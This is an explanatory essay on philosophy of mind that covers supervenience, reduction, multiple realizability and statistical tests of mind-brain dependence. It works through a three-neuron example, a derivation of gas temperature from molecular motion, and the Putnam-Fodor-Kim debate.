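# Whether mental states can be traced to their physical causes, and whether statistical models of mind hide the explanation

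## What do "supervenience", "reduction" and "statistical model of mind" mean?

Philosophy of mind studies what thoughts, feelings and perceptions are, and how they relate to brains and bodies. Most philosophers of mind today are physicalists, which means they think everything in the universe is in some fundamental sense physical, including a person's beliefs and pains. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an online reference work from MIT Press, describes this position as nearly universal among philosophers and cognitive scientists.

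A physicalist can be sure that a pain depends on the brain without knowing which features of the brain matter, or why they go with pain and not with an itch. Cognitive scientists face a similar gap when they build models from data. A model may predict what people will choose, or how they will pronounce a word, while its builders still don't know the steps by which people do it. In both cases, a lower level maps reliably to a higher one, and nobody understands why.

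### Supervenience

The word "supervenience" came into philosophy of mind from ethics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination*, R. M. Hare used it in 1952 to make the point that a man could not match Saint Francis in circumstances and conduct and yet fail to be good. Donald Davidson applied it to the mind in 1970 in *Mental Events*, which defends the view that every mental event is a physical event even though no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. Davidson added that mental characteristics still depend on physical ones in some sense. On his formulation, no two events can match physically in every way and still differ in "some mental respect", and an object cannot change mentally without also changing physically. In 1986, David Lewis summarized the idea as "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort".

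Supervenience means that two people in exactly the same physical state could not differ in what they feel, not just that no two such people ever have. Philosophers disagree about how strong this "could not" is, and distinguish weak, strong and global versions of the thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), almost everyone accepts some version, even dualists in the tradition of Descartes, who take mind and body to be separate things.

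Lewis illustrates supervenience with a dot-matrix picture, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. The picture consists only of dots and blanks on a grid, yet it can be symmetrical or cluttered. Nobody can make a symmetrical picture lopsided without adding, removing or moving a dot, so the symmetry supervenes on the dots. The dependence runs only one way, because many different arrangements of dots are symmetrical. Many physicalists likewise allow that two people could feel the same pain while their brains differed in the details.

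The physical states on which a mental state supervenes are its physical base, which can include states outside the brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a hallucination and a genuine perception could involve exactly the same brain activity. If so, whether an experience is a hallucination depends on something outside the brain.

### Two questions about causes

Talk of "tracing a mental state to its causes" conflates two questions. Suppose a man is remembering his grandmother's kitchen. We can ask what in his present physical state constitutes his remembering, and what makes it a memory of the kitchen rather than the garden. We can also ask which earlier events produced the memory, such as childhood visits and a smell this morning that brought it back. Following Wesley Salmon, philosophers of science call an answer to the first question a constitutive explanation and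 an answer to the second an etiological one.

The same split applies to whole capacities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of episodic memory, which is memory of particular past events. Researchers who ask how people encode these memories look for working parts in the brain and what each one does. Those who ask how children develop the capacity look at the growth of the hippocampus and how parents interact with their children.

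Supervenience relates a mental state to its physical make-up, not to what happened beforehand. A scientist who knew the complete physical base of the man's memory might still be unable to work out how it got there, and a film of his entire childhood would not show which cells store it now. Make-up and history can't be fully separated, though, because what makes some mental states what they are includes their history. For example, whether the man remembers the kitchen or only seems to remember it depends partly on whether he was ever in it.

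### Reduction, mechanism and two further terms

Davidson said explicitly that supervenience does not entail reducibility "through law or definition". He drew a comparison with logic. In a consistent formal language that can express some mathematics and describe its own sentences, two sentences cannot differ in truth without differing in how they are written. Yet no description of how sentences are written, however complicated, picks out all and only the true ones. Davidson warned against pressing the comparison, since he had no such proof about the mind. He allowed that some physical description might happen to fit each mental term exactly, in the form of "a lengthy and uninstructive alternation", meaning a long list of physical states joined by "or". But he denied that such a list would amount to a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and the Explanatory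 Primacy of the Physical*, he never gave an argument for supervenience itself, although he thought that any acceptable theory of mind and body required it.

"Reduction" has a stronger and a weaker use. Reductionists about the mind usually hold that mental phenomena are identical to physical phenomena, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism* explains. A reductive explanation is an account that shows why the lower-level facts bring about the higher-level fact, and not merely that they do. The Open University gives reproduction as an example: biologists explain it by genetic and cellular processes, and those in turn by chemistry and physics. (One classic recipe for reduction relies on bridge laws, statements that link a term of the higher-level theory to terms of the lower-level one.)

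Such an explanation often supplies a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system, what each part does, and how they are organised to produce the phenomenon. This is close to the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). Organisation is the key part of the definition. A clock would not keep time if its parts swapped places, whereas a heap of sand weighs the same however its grains are arranged.

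Multiple realizability is the possibility that many different kinds of physical state can produce the same kind of mental state. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on very different structures, called mushroom bodies, in bees. If that is right, memory is not identical to any single kind of brain state. This is a large part of why supervenience became popular, since it let philosophers say that the mental depends only on the physical without saying that the two are the same.

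Philosophers still disagree about how common multiple realization is. In one famous experiment, researchers rerouted the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent. Sceptics reply that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of a visual cortex, so the two realizers of sight were less different than they seemed.

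Causal closure is the thesis that every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. An arm rises because muscles contract, the muscles contract because nerves fire, and explaining the movement never requires a nonphysical cause. Physicalists argue that beliefs and desires must therefore be physical, since they also make arms rise. Closure is also a premise of the exclusion argument, though, which concludes that a mental cause distinct from the physical one would add nothing.

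### Three things called statistical

The simplest of them is a model fitted to data in order to predict. For example, a psychologist records several thousand choices between gambles and writes down a formula with a few adjustable numbers, such as how heavily a loss counts against a gain of the same size. A computer searches for the numbers that bring the formula closest to the recorded choices, and she then tests the formula on choices she kept out of the search. A statistical model of mind is a model of this sort, fitted to data on behaviour or brains, and researchers judge it first by how well it predicts new data. Such a model can predict well without explaining anything, just as a falling barometer lets people predict a storm but does not help cause it.

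The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the usual connectionist network as a set of simple units, roughly analogous to neurons, joined by weighted connections. Input units take in features of a stimulus, output units give the answer, and hidden units lie in between. Each hidden or output unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*. With incoming activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, its own activation is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ). The function may, for instance, keep the unit at zero until the sum reaches a threshold. Since all the units compute roughly the same thing, what a network can do depends mostly on its weights, which start out random and are adjusted by training. In backpropagation, the most widely used method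 of training from examples with known answers, a program presents an example, compares the network's output with the correct one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training typically takes hundreds of thousands of such rounds. NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to read English text aloud, first produced random noise, then something like babbling, and eventually pronounced words fairly well, including words in text from outside its training set.

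A network like NETtalk is also fitted to data, so it is not sharply distinct from the psychologist's formula. But connectionists offer their networks as models of how cognition works, not just as tools for prediction.

In statistical physics, by contrast, a physicist who studies a gas starts with the molecules and the laws they obey, then averages over enormous numbers of them to work out why the gas as a whole behaves as it does. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and predicts well enough, but it only describes the regularity, so it doesn't explain why a heated gas expands. The averaging does explain it, because it shows how what the molecules do adds up to a pressure on the walls of the container, even though the physicist doesn't follow each molecule. The charge that statistical models hide the mechanism must therefore be about fitted models and trained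 networks, since statistical physics starts from the mechanism.

### Three neurons

Three neurons, A, B and C, can illustrate these distinctions. Each either fires or stays silent, so together they have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible physical states. A higher-level state, M, is present when at least two of the three fire. An output neuron receives a connection of weight 1 from each of the three and has a threshold of 2, so it fires exactly when M is present.

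| A | B | C | Number firing | M | Output neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | silent | 0 | absent | silent |
| fires | silent | silent | 1 | absent | silent |
| silent | fires | silent | 1 | absent | silent |
| silent | silent | fires | 1 | absent | silent |
| fires | fires | silent | 2 | present | fires |
| fires | silent | fires | 2 | present | fires |
| silent | fires | fires | 2 | present | fires |
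| fires | fires | fires | 3 | present | fires |

M stands in for a mental state. The example is useful because every fact about it fits on one page. It does not require three neurons to remember or feel anything, and it is not evidence that real mental states work by counting.

M supervenes on A, B and C because it cannot appear or vanish unless at least one of them changes. But a neuron can change without M changing, as in six of the twelve pairs of rows that differ in a single neuron. M is also multiply realizable, though only modestly, since four different physical states bring it about. Speaking of M means sorting the eight states into two groups, which is a form of coarse-graining.

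Suppose A and B are firing and C is silent. The fact that two neurons are firing now makes M present. Whatever set off A and B a moment earlier led to M, but the table doesn't include it.

The table also contains a short version of Davidson's uninstructive alternation: A and B without C, A and C without B, B and C without A, or all three. Reading down the column of totals shows that this list amounts to "at least two". With thirty neurons, the table would have more than a billion rows, and a researcher could look up M in it without error and never find out that there was a rule.

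## If mental states never change without a physical change, does that explain them?

"No mental difference without a physical difference" doesn't specify which things to compare. They could be two people in the same possible world, two people in different possible worlds, or two whole possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world counts as one. Each comparison gives a different thesis, and some of these theses permit things that no physicalist believes.

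### Weak, strong and global supervenience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Supervenience* collects the formal definitions. Applied to mental and physical properties, the three main ones are these:

- Weak supervenience: within any single world *w*, whenever two individuals *x* and *y* match physically in every way, they match mentally too.
- Strong supervenience: for any worlds *w*₁ and *w*₂, any *x* in *w*₁ and any *y* in *w*₂, if *x* and *y* are physically exactly alike, then they are mentally exactly alike.
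- Global supervenience: for any worlds *w*₁ and *w*₂, if physical properties have the same pattern of distribution throughout both, then so do mental properties.

Strong supervenience entails the other two. Weak supervenience does not entail strong supervenience, because it only compares people within the same world. It rules out anyone in your world who is physically identical to you but feels something different, yet it allows that you could have been in exactly your present physical state and felt nothing.

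Some properties do work like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of having said something true. If two people in one world have asserted exactly the same things, then either both have said something true or neither has. In another world the facts are different, so someone there could make the same assertions and say nothing true. Jaegwon Kim argued that strong supervenience would commit Davidson to the strict psychophysical laws he denied, and Davidson later said he had meant only weak supervenience. But with assertions it is obvious why the property varies between worlds and not within them, and Davidson needs to give a similar reason for pains and beliefs.

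Global supervenience has a different weakness, which Kim pointed out in 1987. Suppose a world differs physically from ours only by an extra ammonia molecule in one of Saturn's rings. Global supervenience allows that world to contain no minds at all, because it requires worlds to match mentally only if they match physically. A physicalist will object that a molecule near Saturn has nothing to do with whether people on Earth are conscious.

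The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* describes two women, Carla and Marla, who live in different possible worlds but whose bodies match in every detail. Strong supervenience requires them to be mentally alike, even if their worlds differ, because it compares individuals rather than whole worlds. But if Marla has one extra electron in a toenail, the women are no longer physically identical, and strong supervenience allows them to differ mentally by any amount.

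| Form | Extra ammonia molecule near Saturn | Extra electron in a toenail |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | permits a mental difference between the worlds | permits a mental difference |
| Strong | forbids a mental difference between Carla and Marla | permits a mental difference |
| Global | permits a mental difference between the worlds | permits a mental difference |

None of the three definitions picks out the physical features that matter, so philosophers have tried to revise them to exclude irrelevant ones. Terence Horgan proposed comparing regions of space and time instead of people. Without the toenail, Carla and Marla fill regions that match exactly, so those regions must match mentally. No thoughts go on in the toenail, so the whole women must match mentally too. Kim suggested using only minimal bases, which are physical conditions that guarantee a mental state and have no part that would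 guarantee it alone.

Minimal bases are easy to find in the three-neuron example. When A and B fire and C is silent, the firing of A and B is enough for M, and C's silence is as irrelevant as the toenail. For a brain, the definition gives no procedure for finding which parts of the physical state are irrelevant. Jeffrey Poland worried that even a minimal sufficient condition for a mental state might not be the condition in virtue of which the state occurs.

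Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment gives another reason to extend the base beyond the body. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" isn't H₂O. Someone there who matches you inside seems to be thinking about a different liquid when she thinks about what she calls "water". If so, the content of her thought doesn't supervene on what is inside her. Kim replied that strong supervenience can still hold if the base includes relations to surroundings, such as having interacted with H₂O. But the base can't include every relation. "Living in a universe with exactly this physical make-up" is also a relation, and allowing it turns strong supervenience back into global supervenience, which still has the Saturn problem.

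An example from Paull and Sider shows that global supervenience can hold where strong supervenience fails. Suppose an object has property M* when it has P and some other object has Q. One world contains a P-object and a Q-object, and another contains only a P-object. The two P-objects are alike with respect to P and Q, but only the first has M*, so strong supervenience on P and Q fails. Global supervenience still holds, because the worlds differ in whether anything has Q. M* is relational, but the properties in the base are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a suitably strict form of global supervenience entails strong supervenience if the base includes the relational properties that one can build from its members.

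"Suitably strict" matters because "the same pattern" is ambiguous. Suppose two worlds each contain a pair of physically identical twins, one in pain and one not. If we match the twins in pain with each other and the pain-free twins with each other, the worlds are the same both physically and mentally. A lenient version of global supervenience requires only that some such matching exist, so it allows this case even though physically identical twins differ in whether they are in pain. The strict version requires every matching that preserves physical properties to preserve mental ones. It rules this case out, because matching a twin in pain with a pain-free twin preserves their physical properties but not their mental ones.

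Philosophers disagree about how much these distinctions matter. Moyer, in *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong*, argues against Kim that all three forms are equivalent for a large class of properties. Shagrir (2013), in *Concepts of Supervenience Revisited*, concludes that strict global supervenience is the most useful notion available.

All these definitions are also ambiguous, because "possible" can mean possible under the actual laws of nature or possible under any laws. The Wiedemann–Franz law, for example, links how well a metal conducts electricity to how well it conducts heat. Two metals cannot differ in one without differing in the other, but only because of this law, which many philosophers think could have been different. Almost everyone accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical under the actual laws. Physicalists and their opponents disagree about whether it also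 does so in every possible world, including worlds with different laws. David Chalmers thinks there could have been a "zombie", a physical duplicate of a conscious person with no experience, although the actual laws rule one out.

### What covariation leaves unexplained

If a woman's pain never changes unless the neural firing in her brain changes, several views of pain could still be true. Her pain may be that firing. Pain may instead be whatever state results from bodily damage and makes people wince and seek help, with the firing filling that role in humans. Philosophers would then say that the firing realises the pain. Pain may also be a fundamental property that appears when matter reaches a certain complexity, under a law that can't be derived from any other law, which is roughly what C. D. Broad and other British emergentists believed about emergent properties in the 1920s. Or she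 may have an immaterial mind whose states vary in step with her body's. The covariation is the same on each view, so a neuroscientist who recorded every firing and every pain could not tell from the records which view was right.

The main complaint against supervenience as a theory of mind is that it identifies a regularity without explaining it. Kim wrote in 1993 that a supervenience thesis "itself says nothing about the nature of the dependence involved". The possible explanations he listed included causation, the relation of parts to a whole, a connection in meaning, divine planning, as Malebranche and Leibniz believed, and a brute fact that we have to accept "with natural piety".

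Some cases of supervenience don't involve dependence. A sphere's surface area supervenes on its volume and its volume on its surface area, but at most one can be more basic than the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being both a kangaroo and not a kangaroo supervenes on being dusty. Nothing can be both, so no two things can differ in that respect, whether or not they differ in how dusty they are. The supervenience is therefore trivial, and the property doesn't depend on dustiness.

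Saying that a law of nature links this firing to pain only shifts the question to why that law holds. Physicalists accept that explanation stops somewhere, perhaps at the basic laws of physics. But they can't comfortably accept an extra basic law about pain, because then the physical facts and laws alone would not determine whether someone is in pain.

Horgan concluded from this that a materialist needs something stricter, "superdupervenience", a word coined by William Lycan. Horgan defined it as "ontological supervenience that is robustly explainable in a materialistically acceptable way". The explanation must not itself appeal to a brute link between mind and matter. This requirement excludes emergentists, who accept supervenience but offer no explanation of why it holds.

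Two samples can't differ in whether they are water without differing in whether they are H₂O, because being water is being H₂O. In the three-neuron example, M can't change unless a neuron changes, because M consists in at least two neurons firing. This second explanation is easy to give because M was simply defined that way. Nobody defined pain by counting neurons, so a claim that pain consists in a certain pattern of firing would need its own support.

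Defenders of supervenience reply that the complaint asks too much of it. Physicalism is a view about what there is, and mental states could depend wholly on physical ones in a way humans will never understand. Physicalism would then be true, but superdupervenience would be out of reach. Kim himself called mind–body supervenience "the minimal physicalist commitment", which is a claim about what every physicalist must accept, not about what would explain mental states. Polger makes a related argument in *Physicalism and Moorean Supervenience*. G. E. Moore thought that goodness depends on a thing's nature without reducing to it. Horgan based his demands on physicalists on the conclusion that they can't accept this kind of dependence. Polger denies that Moorean supervenience is in itself incompatible with physicalism.

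The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a supervenience thesis can be part of an explanation if its author specifies the kind of necessity involved. If physical laws alone guarantee that the same firing brings the same pain, then those laws explain the covariation. If laws that mention pain are also needed, they are part of the explanation, even if physicalists dislike that. This is fair, but someone first has to find out which laws guarantee the covariation, and evidence that pain and firing vary together can't show which laws those are.

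So the reply defends physicalism but gives up on supervenience as an explanation. Supervenience isn't enough even to state physicalism, because a dualist can accept it too. Physicalists usually add that everything concrete is made entirely of physical things, or that physical states realise all mental ones. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers today are more likely to express the dependence in terms of grounding, where one fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first. Grounding has a direction, which supervenience lacks, so it avoids the problem of the dusty kangaroo. But someone who is told that she is in pain in virtue of her neurons' firing can still wonder why that firing should hurt.

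### Intelligible supervenience

*Mental causation is not load-bearing*, a 2026 post on the blog Unstable Ontology, proposes a standard that resembles Horgan's but concerns what people can understand. Mental facts supervene *intelligibly* on physical facts if it isn't mysterious why the physical facts imply them. Its example is a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as a program running on another computer. The virtual machine may have its own memory and files, but these can't change unless the underlying hardware changes, which is ordinary supervenience. The supervenience is also intelligible, because an engineer who knows the hardware specifications and what each instruction does can work out the virtual machine's state from the hardware's state, and can see why it is in that state and no other.

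The blog post contrasts this with the experienced redness of red. Many philosophers find it mysterious how any state of the neurons could lead to that experience, so if redness supervenes on neurons, it doesn't do so intelligibly, at least for now. An intelligible account unpacks both the higher-level concept and the lower-level one until the connection no longer looks arbitrary. Such an account may need years of experiments, so this standard is less demanding than requiring the mental facts to follow from the physical ones by reasoning alone. But the account can't contain an opaque bridge law, which states only that this neural state goes with that experience. The post's larger claim is that this kind of intelligibility does more to explain why people's reports about their minds are accurate than a causal role for the mind would.

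The virtual machine is easier to explain than the brain because engineers designed it, wrote down its rules, and chose high-level concepts, such as "file", so that the hardware would fit them. Neuroscientists have no specification for the brain, and nobody designed pain to be easy to read off neurons. Still, the example shows what a mere mapping lacks. A second engineer who had no specifications, only an enormous list pairing every hardware state with the matching state of the virtual machine, could answer questions as accurately as the first, but she would understand no more than someone looking up M in the thirty-neuron table.

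### Testing supervenience with data

The second engineer's position is close to that of a scientist who studies supervenience statistically. Vogelstein, Vogelstein and Priebe (2009), in *Are mental properties supervenient on brain properties?*, worked out how much such a scientist could learn. They start from Davidson's formulation and turn it into a statement about probabilities. Let *F* be the joint distribution of minds and brains, meaning how often each mental state occurs together with each brain state. Minds statistically supervene on brains, for that distribution, if two cases with the same brain state have zero probability of differing mentally:

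P(*m* ≠ *m′* | *b* = *b′*) = 0

This leaves out the "could not" in the philosophers' definitions. It applies to the brains that the distribution covers. Physicalists expect it to hold, and so do dualists who believe that laws link mind and brain.

A classifier is any rule *g* that takes a brain state and returns a guess about the mental state. Its error rate, *L*(*g*), is the probability that the guess is wrong. Statisticians call the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve the Bayes error, written *L*\*. Statistical supervenience holds exactly when *L*\* = 0. If each brain state goes with only one mental state, a classifier that returns that mental state is never wrong. If some brain state goes with one mental state 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, even the best classifier can return only one guess for that brain state, and it will be wrong in a tenth of those cases.

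Vogelstein and colleagues prove that a scientist cannot test supervenience by checking whether the Bayes error is zero. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 new brains. If its true error rate were one in 10,000, it would still do this about 90% of the time. A perfect score on a million brains would rule out an error rate of one in 10,000 but not one in a billion. However much data the scientist collects, some error rate above zero would very probably have given the same perfect score, so she can never reject the hypothesis that the error is above zero.

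They therefore relax the definition. Minds ε-supervene on brains if the Bayes error is below some chosen number ε, such as 0.1. To test this, the scientist trains a classifier on one set of brains, tries it on a separate set, and counts the mistakes. She then calculates the probability of so few mistakes if the true error rate were exactly ε. If that probability is below a threshold fixed beforehand, such as 1%, she concludes that ε-supervenience holds. The inference is sound because no classifier can beat the Bayes error on average, so if a classifier's true error rate is below 0.1, the Bayes error is too.

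If the classifier does badly, either the mental property doesn't ε-supervene on the brain property or the classifier hasn't seen enough examples. With enough examples, the paper's classifiers approach the Bayes error whatever the distribution, but statisticians have proved that the approach can be arbitrarily slow, so no sample size is large enough for every case. Suppose a mental state is present exactly when an odd number of thirty neurons fire. The state supervenes exactly on those neurons, but changing any one of them flips it, so a classifier that judges a brain by similar brains would do little better than guessing after a thousand examples. The paper acknowledges that even ε-supervenience fails Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be falsifiable.

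To show that the test is practical, they simulated *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm, assuming that every worm's nervous system has the same 279 neurons. One class of simulated worms had wiring close to published counts of the synapses between each pair of neurons. In the other class, they altered the connections that earlier research had tied to behaviour evoked by odours, shifting the expected number of synapses in each by a random amount between −5 and 5. They then added random variation to every worm. A worm's class was its "mental property" and represented whether it showed the behaviour.

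Their classifier was a nearest-neighbour rule. It stores the wiring of every training worm as a grid of 279 × 279 numbers. To classify a new worm, it measures how far that worm's grid is from each stored one and assigns the most common class among the closest ones. With 180 training worms per class, it used the 53 closest and misclassified 5.7% of 1,000 test worms.

With ε = 0.1, the borderline hypothesis predicts 100 mistakes in 1,000 trials, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5. The classifier made 57, about 4.5 standard deviations fewer than expected. If the hypothesis were true, a result that low would occur roughly once in a million experiments, so the data easily pass a test with a 1% threshold.

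The worms were simulated, and the authors built the dependence into the simulation. The Bayes error was approximately zero by construction, so almost all of the 57 mistakes came from the classifier's limited training. The simulation shows that the test can detect a dependence of roughly this size with a few hundred examples, but it provides no evidence that the behaviour of real worms depends on their wiring, let alone that human thoughts do. The authors thought an experiment on real worms was feasible, but warned that real samples aren't independent of one another and that measurements of mental properties, such as psychiatric diagnoses, are often unreliable.

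Passing the test on real data would also show less than the word "supervenience" suggests. With ε = 0.1, physically identical brains could still differ mentally often enough to produce a 5% error, and a nonphysical soul could be responsible. Failing the test might reflect genuine chance. *What is Stochastic Supervenience?* (Zhang, 2025) develops the idea, which Kim had called "clearly coherent", that a physical state fixes the probabilities of the higher-level states but not which one occurs. Ordinary supervenience is the special case in which one outcome always has probability 1. If every brain state gave one mental state an 80% chance and another a 20% chance, the best classifier would be wrong a fifth of the time, even though brain states would still fix the probabilities of mental states.

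An error of that size could equally mean that the scientist had left something out. A wiring diagram doesn't record which neurons are firing, so a mental state that depends on firing will look random to someone who only has the diagram. Zhang counts the randomness as real only if it would remain under every finer description of the physical state in the terms used in the laws of nature. A neuroscientist with a particular scanner can rarely check this.

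### What the classifier doesn't contain

If real worms had passed, the nearest-neighbour rule would have shown that the behaviour depends on the wiring, but not how. The rule adds up differences over the whole grid, relevant or not, so it doesn't identify the connections that matter. It also doesn't show what any neuron does or the order in which neurons act. In the simulation, the experimenters knew which connections mattered only because they had chosen them.

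The table of the three neurons shows the same thing on a smaller scale. A nearest-neighbour rule that has stored all eight rows always gets M right by finding the matching row. Because the eight rows are all the possible cases, this even establishes exact supervenience, which no sample could do. But suppose we delete the row in which A and B fire and C is silent, then apply the rule to that case. The three closest rows are A alone, B alone, and all three firing. M is absent in two of them, so the rule wrongly predicts by majority vote that M is absent. Deleting any one of six of the eight rows causes the same error, and the only exceptions are the rows in which all three neurons fire or none do. Someone who understands that M requires at least two firing neurons doesn't need the missing row.

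A perfect mapping also doesn't establish that the lower level causes the higher one. Vogelstein and colleagues imagine two coins that always land the same way up. Each coin's result supervenes on the other's, but the first coin might control the second, the second might control the first, or something else might control both.

Neuroscientists face a version of this problem when they decode mental states from brain activity. A typical study trains a classifier on brain scans from people looking at faces and houses, then uses it to tell from new scans which of the two a person is seeing. If it succeeds, the scans carry information about what the person sees, but this doesn't show that the scanned brain region represents faces and houses, or that the rest of the brain uses such a representation. The classifier can exploit any difference in the data, including differences that no part of the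 brain responds to. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) called the inference from decoding to representation the "decoder's dictum" and argued that it is false because decodability is a poor guide to what a pattern of activity represents.

One defence of the inference is that many decoders are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the measurements. A neuron does something similar with its inputs, so another neuron could in principle read whatever a linear decoder can. But this doesn't show that any neuron does read it. If the output neuron in the three-neuron example receives a connection only from A and has its threshold lowered to 1, it copies A, whatever the value of M. A linear decoder can still recover M perfectly by adding up A, B and C and checking whether the total reaches 2.

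Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein suggest that decoding results become better evidence when researchers tie them to behaviour. That helps, but it can also mislead. In the rewired circuit, the output neuron still agrees with M in six of the eight possible states, so an observer might conclude that M was driving the output. An experimenter can tell the two circuits apart by intervening, which means setting one part of the system from outside and watching what else changes. When A and B are firing and C is silent, silencing B removes M and stops the original output neuron from firing, but the rewired one continues.

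## What would it take to derive a mental state from physical facts?

An experimenter who silences neurons one at a time can find out which of them a mental state depends on. She still has to explain why the activity of those neurons amounts to a pain or a memory. In their best-known successes, physicists answered this kind of question by deduction. For example, they derived the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether mental states could be derived from physical facts in the same way.

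### Nagel's model

The modern debate about reduction began with the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*. On the model he introduced in 1949 and developed in 1961, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the laws of the other. When the two theories use different words, the deduction also needs bridge laws. The word "pain" doesn't occur in the laws of neuroscience, so no conclusion about pain can follow from those laws alone. A miniature reduction might run like this:

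- Law of neuroscience: whenever someone is in neural state N₁, neural state N₂ follows.
- Bridge law: people are in pain exactly when they are in N₁.
- Bridge law: people want a sensation to stop exactly when they are in N₂.
- Law of psychology: whenever people are in pain, they come to want the sensation to stop.

The last line follows from the first three. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* sets out the textbook version, in which every term *F* in the laws of the higher theory needs a corresponding term *P* in the lower theory that applies to exactly the same things, written ∀*x*(*Fx* ⇔ *Px*).

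Nagel regarded reduction as a kind of explanation. He wrote that once scientists knew the detailed physical, chemical and physiological conditions for headaches, "an explanation will have been found for the occurrence of headaches". But dualists can accept all four lines above, just as they can accept supervenience, because the deduction is valid regardless of what makes the bridge laws true. Nagel said in 1970 that a bridge law states either that two properties are identical or that a law connects them, and only an identity would rule out dualism.

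### The temperature of a gas

Nagel's main example was the behaviour of gases, where the bridge law is much less mysterious. Suppose *N* atoms, each of mass *m*, fly about in a cube with sides of length *L*. An atom that hits a wall head-on at speed *v*ₓ bounces back at the same speed, which gives the wall a push of 2*mv*ₓ. It crosses the cube and returns after 2*L*/*v*ₓ seconds, so its average force on the wall is *mv*ₓ²/*L*. Pressure, *p*, is the total force divided by the area of the wall, *L*². Since the atoms move equally in all three dimensions, the average of *v*ₓ² is a third of the average of *v*², the full speed squared. Writing *V* for the volume and ⟨*E*⟩ for the mean kinetic energy of an atom, we get:

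*pV* = ⅓*Nm*⟨*v*²⟩ = ⅔*N*⟨*E*⟩

Temperature doesn't appear anywhere in this equation. Experimenters had found separately that *pV* = *NkT*, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. To derive their law from the mechanics, we need one bridge law:

⟨*E*⟩ = (3/2)*kT*

For helium at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, this gives 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 ≈ 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per atom. A helium atom has a mass of about 6.65 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms. Its root-mean-square speed (the square root of the average squared speed) is therefore √(2⟨*E*⟩/*m*), or nearly 1,370 metres a second.

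If we heat the helium to 600 K in a sealed box, the pressure doubles, although the root-mean-square speed rises by only 41%, to about 1,930 metres a second. We can see why from the derivation. The atoms now hit the walls 1.41 times as often and 1.41 times as hard, and 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2.

It also shows which details don't matter. If two helium atoms swap places, or half the atoms reverse direction, the pressure stays the same, because it depends only on the average of the squared speeds. At a given temperature, the kind of atom doesn't matter either. Neon atoms are about five times as heavy as helium atoms and move at only about 610 metres a second at 300 K, but their mean kinetic energy is the same, so the same number of them in the same box exert the same pressure.

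Heat flow works similarly. When a hot gas and a cold one share a thin wall, collisions pass energy, on average, from the side with more energy per atom to the side with less, until the two averages match. Two bodies have the same temperature when no heat flows between them, so mean kinetic energy does exactly what temperature does. That is why physicists don't treat this bridge law as an unexplained correlation. (Whether a coarse description like "300 K" also gives a better *causal* explanation than a list of atomic speeds is a separate question.)

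The derived law is only approximately true of real helium, whose atoms take up room and attract each other slightly. Some of Nagel's critics, including Paul Feyerabend and Patricia Churchland, objected that his model had no place for a lower theory that corrects the higher one. Nagel answered that reductions may use approximations. The "New Wave" reductionists, among them Paul Churchland and John Bickle, proposed instead that scientists build a replica of the old theory in the vocabulary of the new one, then see how closely it matches the original. If the match is good, scientists can keep the things the old theory described, as they kept temperature. If it is poor, they conclude that those things don't exist, as they did with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The Churchlands thought that beliefs and desires might also turn out not to exist.

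### Pain in an octopus

Most philosophers who gave up on Nagelian reduction of the mind did so because of multiple realizability. In 1967, Hilary Putnam pointed out that mammals, reptiles and molluscs have very different nervous systems, yet all seem able to feel pain. If an octopus can be in pain without being in neural state N₁, then pain in general is not N₁, even if people are in pain exactly when they are in N₁. Putnam thought one such case would refute the identity of pain with N₁.

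In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor extended the argument to almost every science above physics. One of his examples was Gresham's law in economics. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more precious metal, people hoard that one and spend the other. The law concerns monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of shells, banknotes and signed cheques. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", whose items had nothing physical in common. Fodor denied that such a list could figure in a law of physics, so neither economics nor psychology would have proper bridge laws.

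Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 with the example of jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade, all of which happen to be jadeite, and every one is green. That gives her no reason to expect nephrite to be green. If the physical states behind pain are as varied as Putnam and Fodor said, Kim argued, then experiments on human pain give no basis for predicting anything about octopus pain. So there would be no laws about pain in general to reduce. Scientists could still reduce human pain to one neural state, lizard pain to another and octopus pain to a third.

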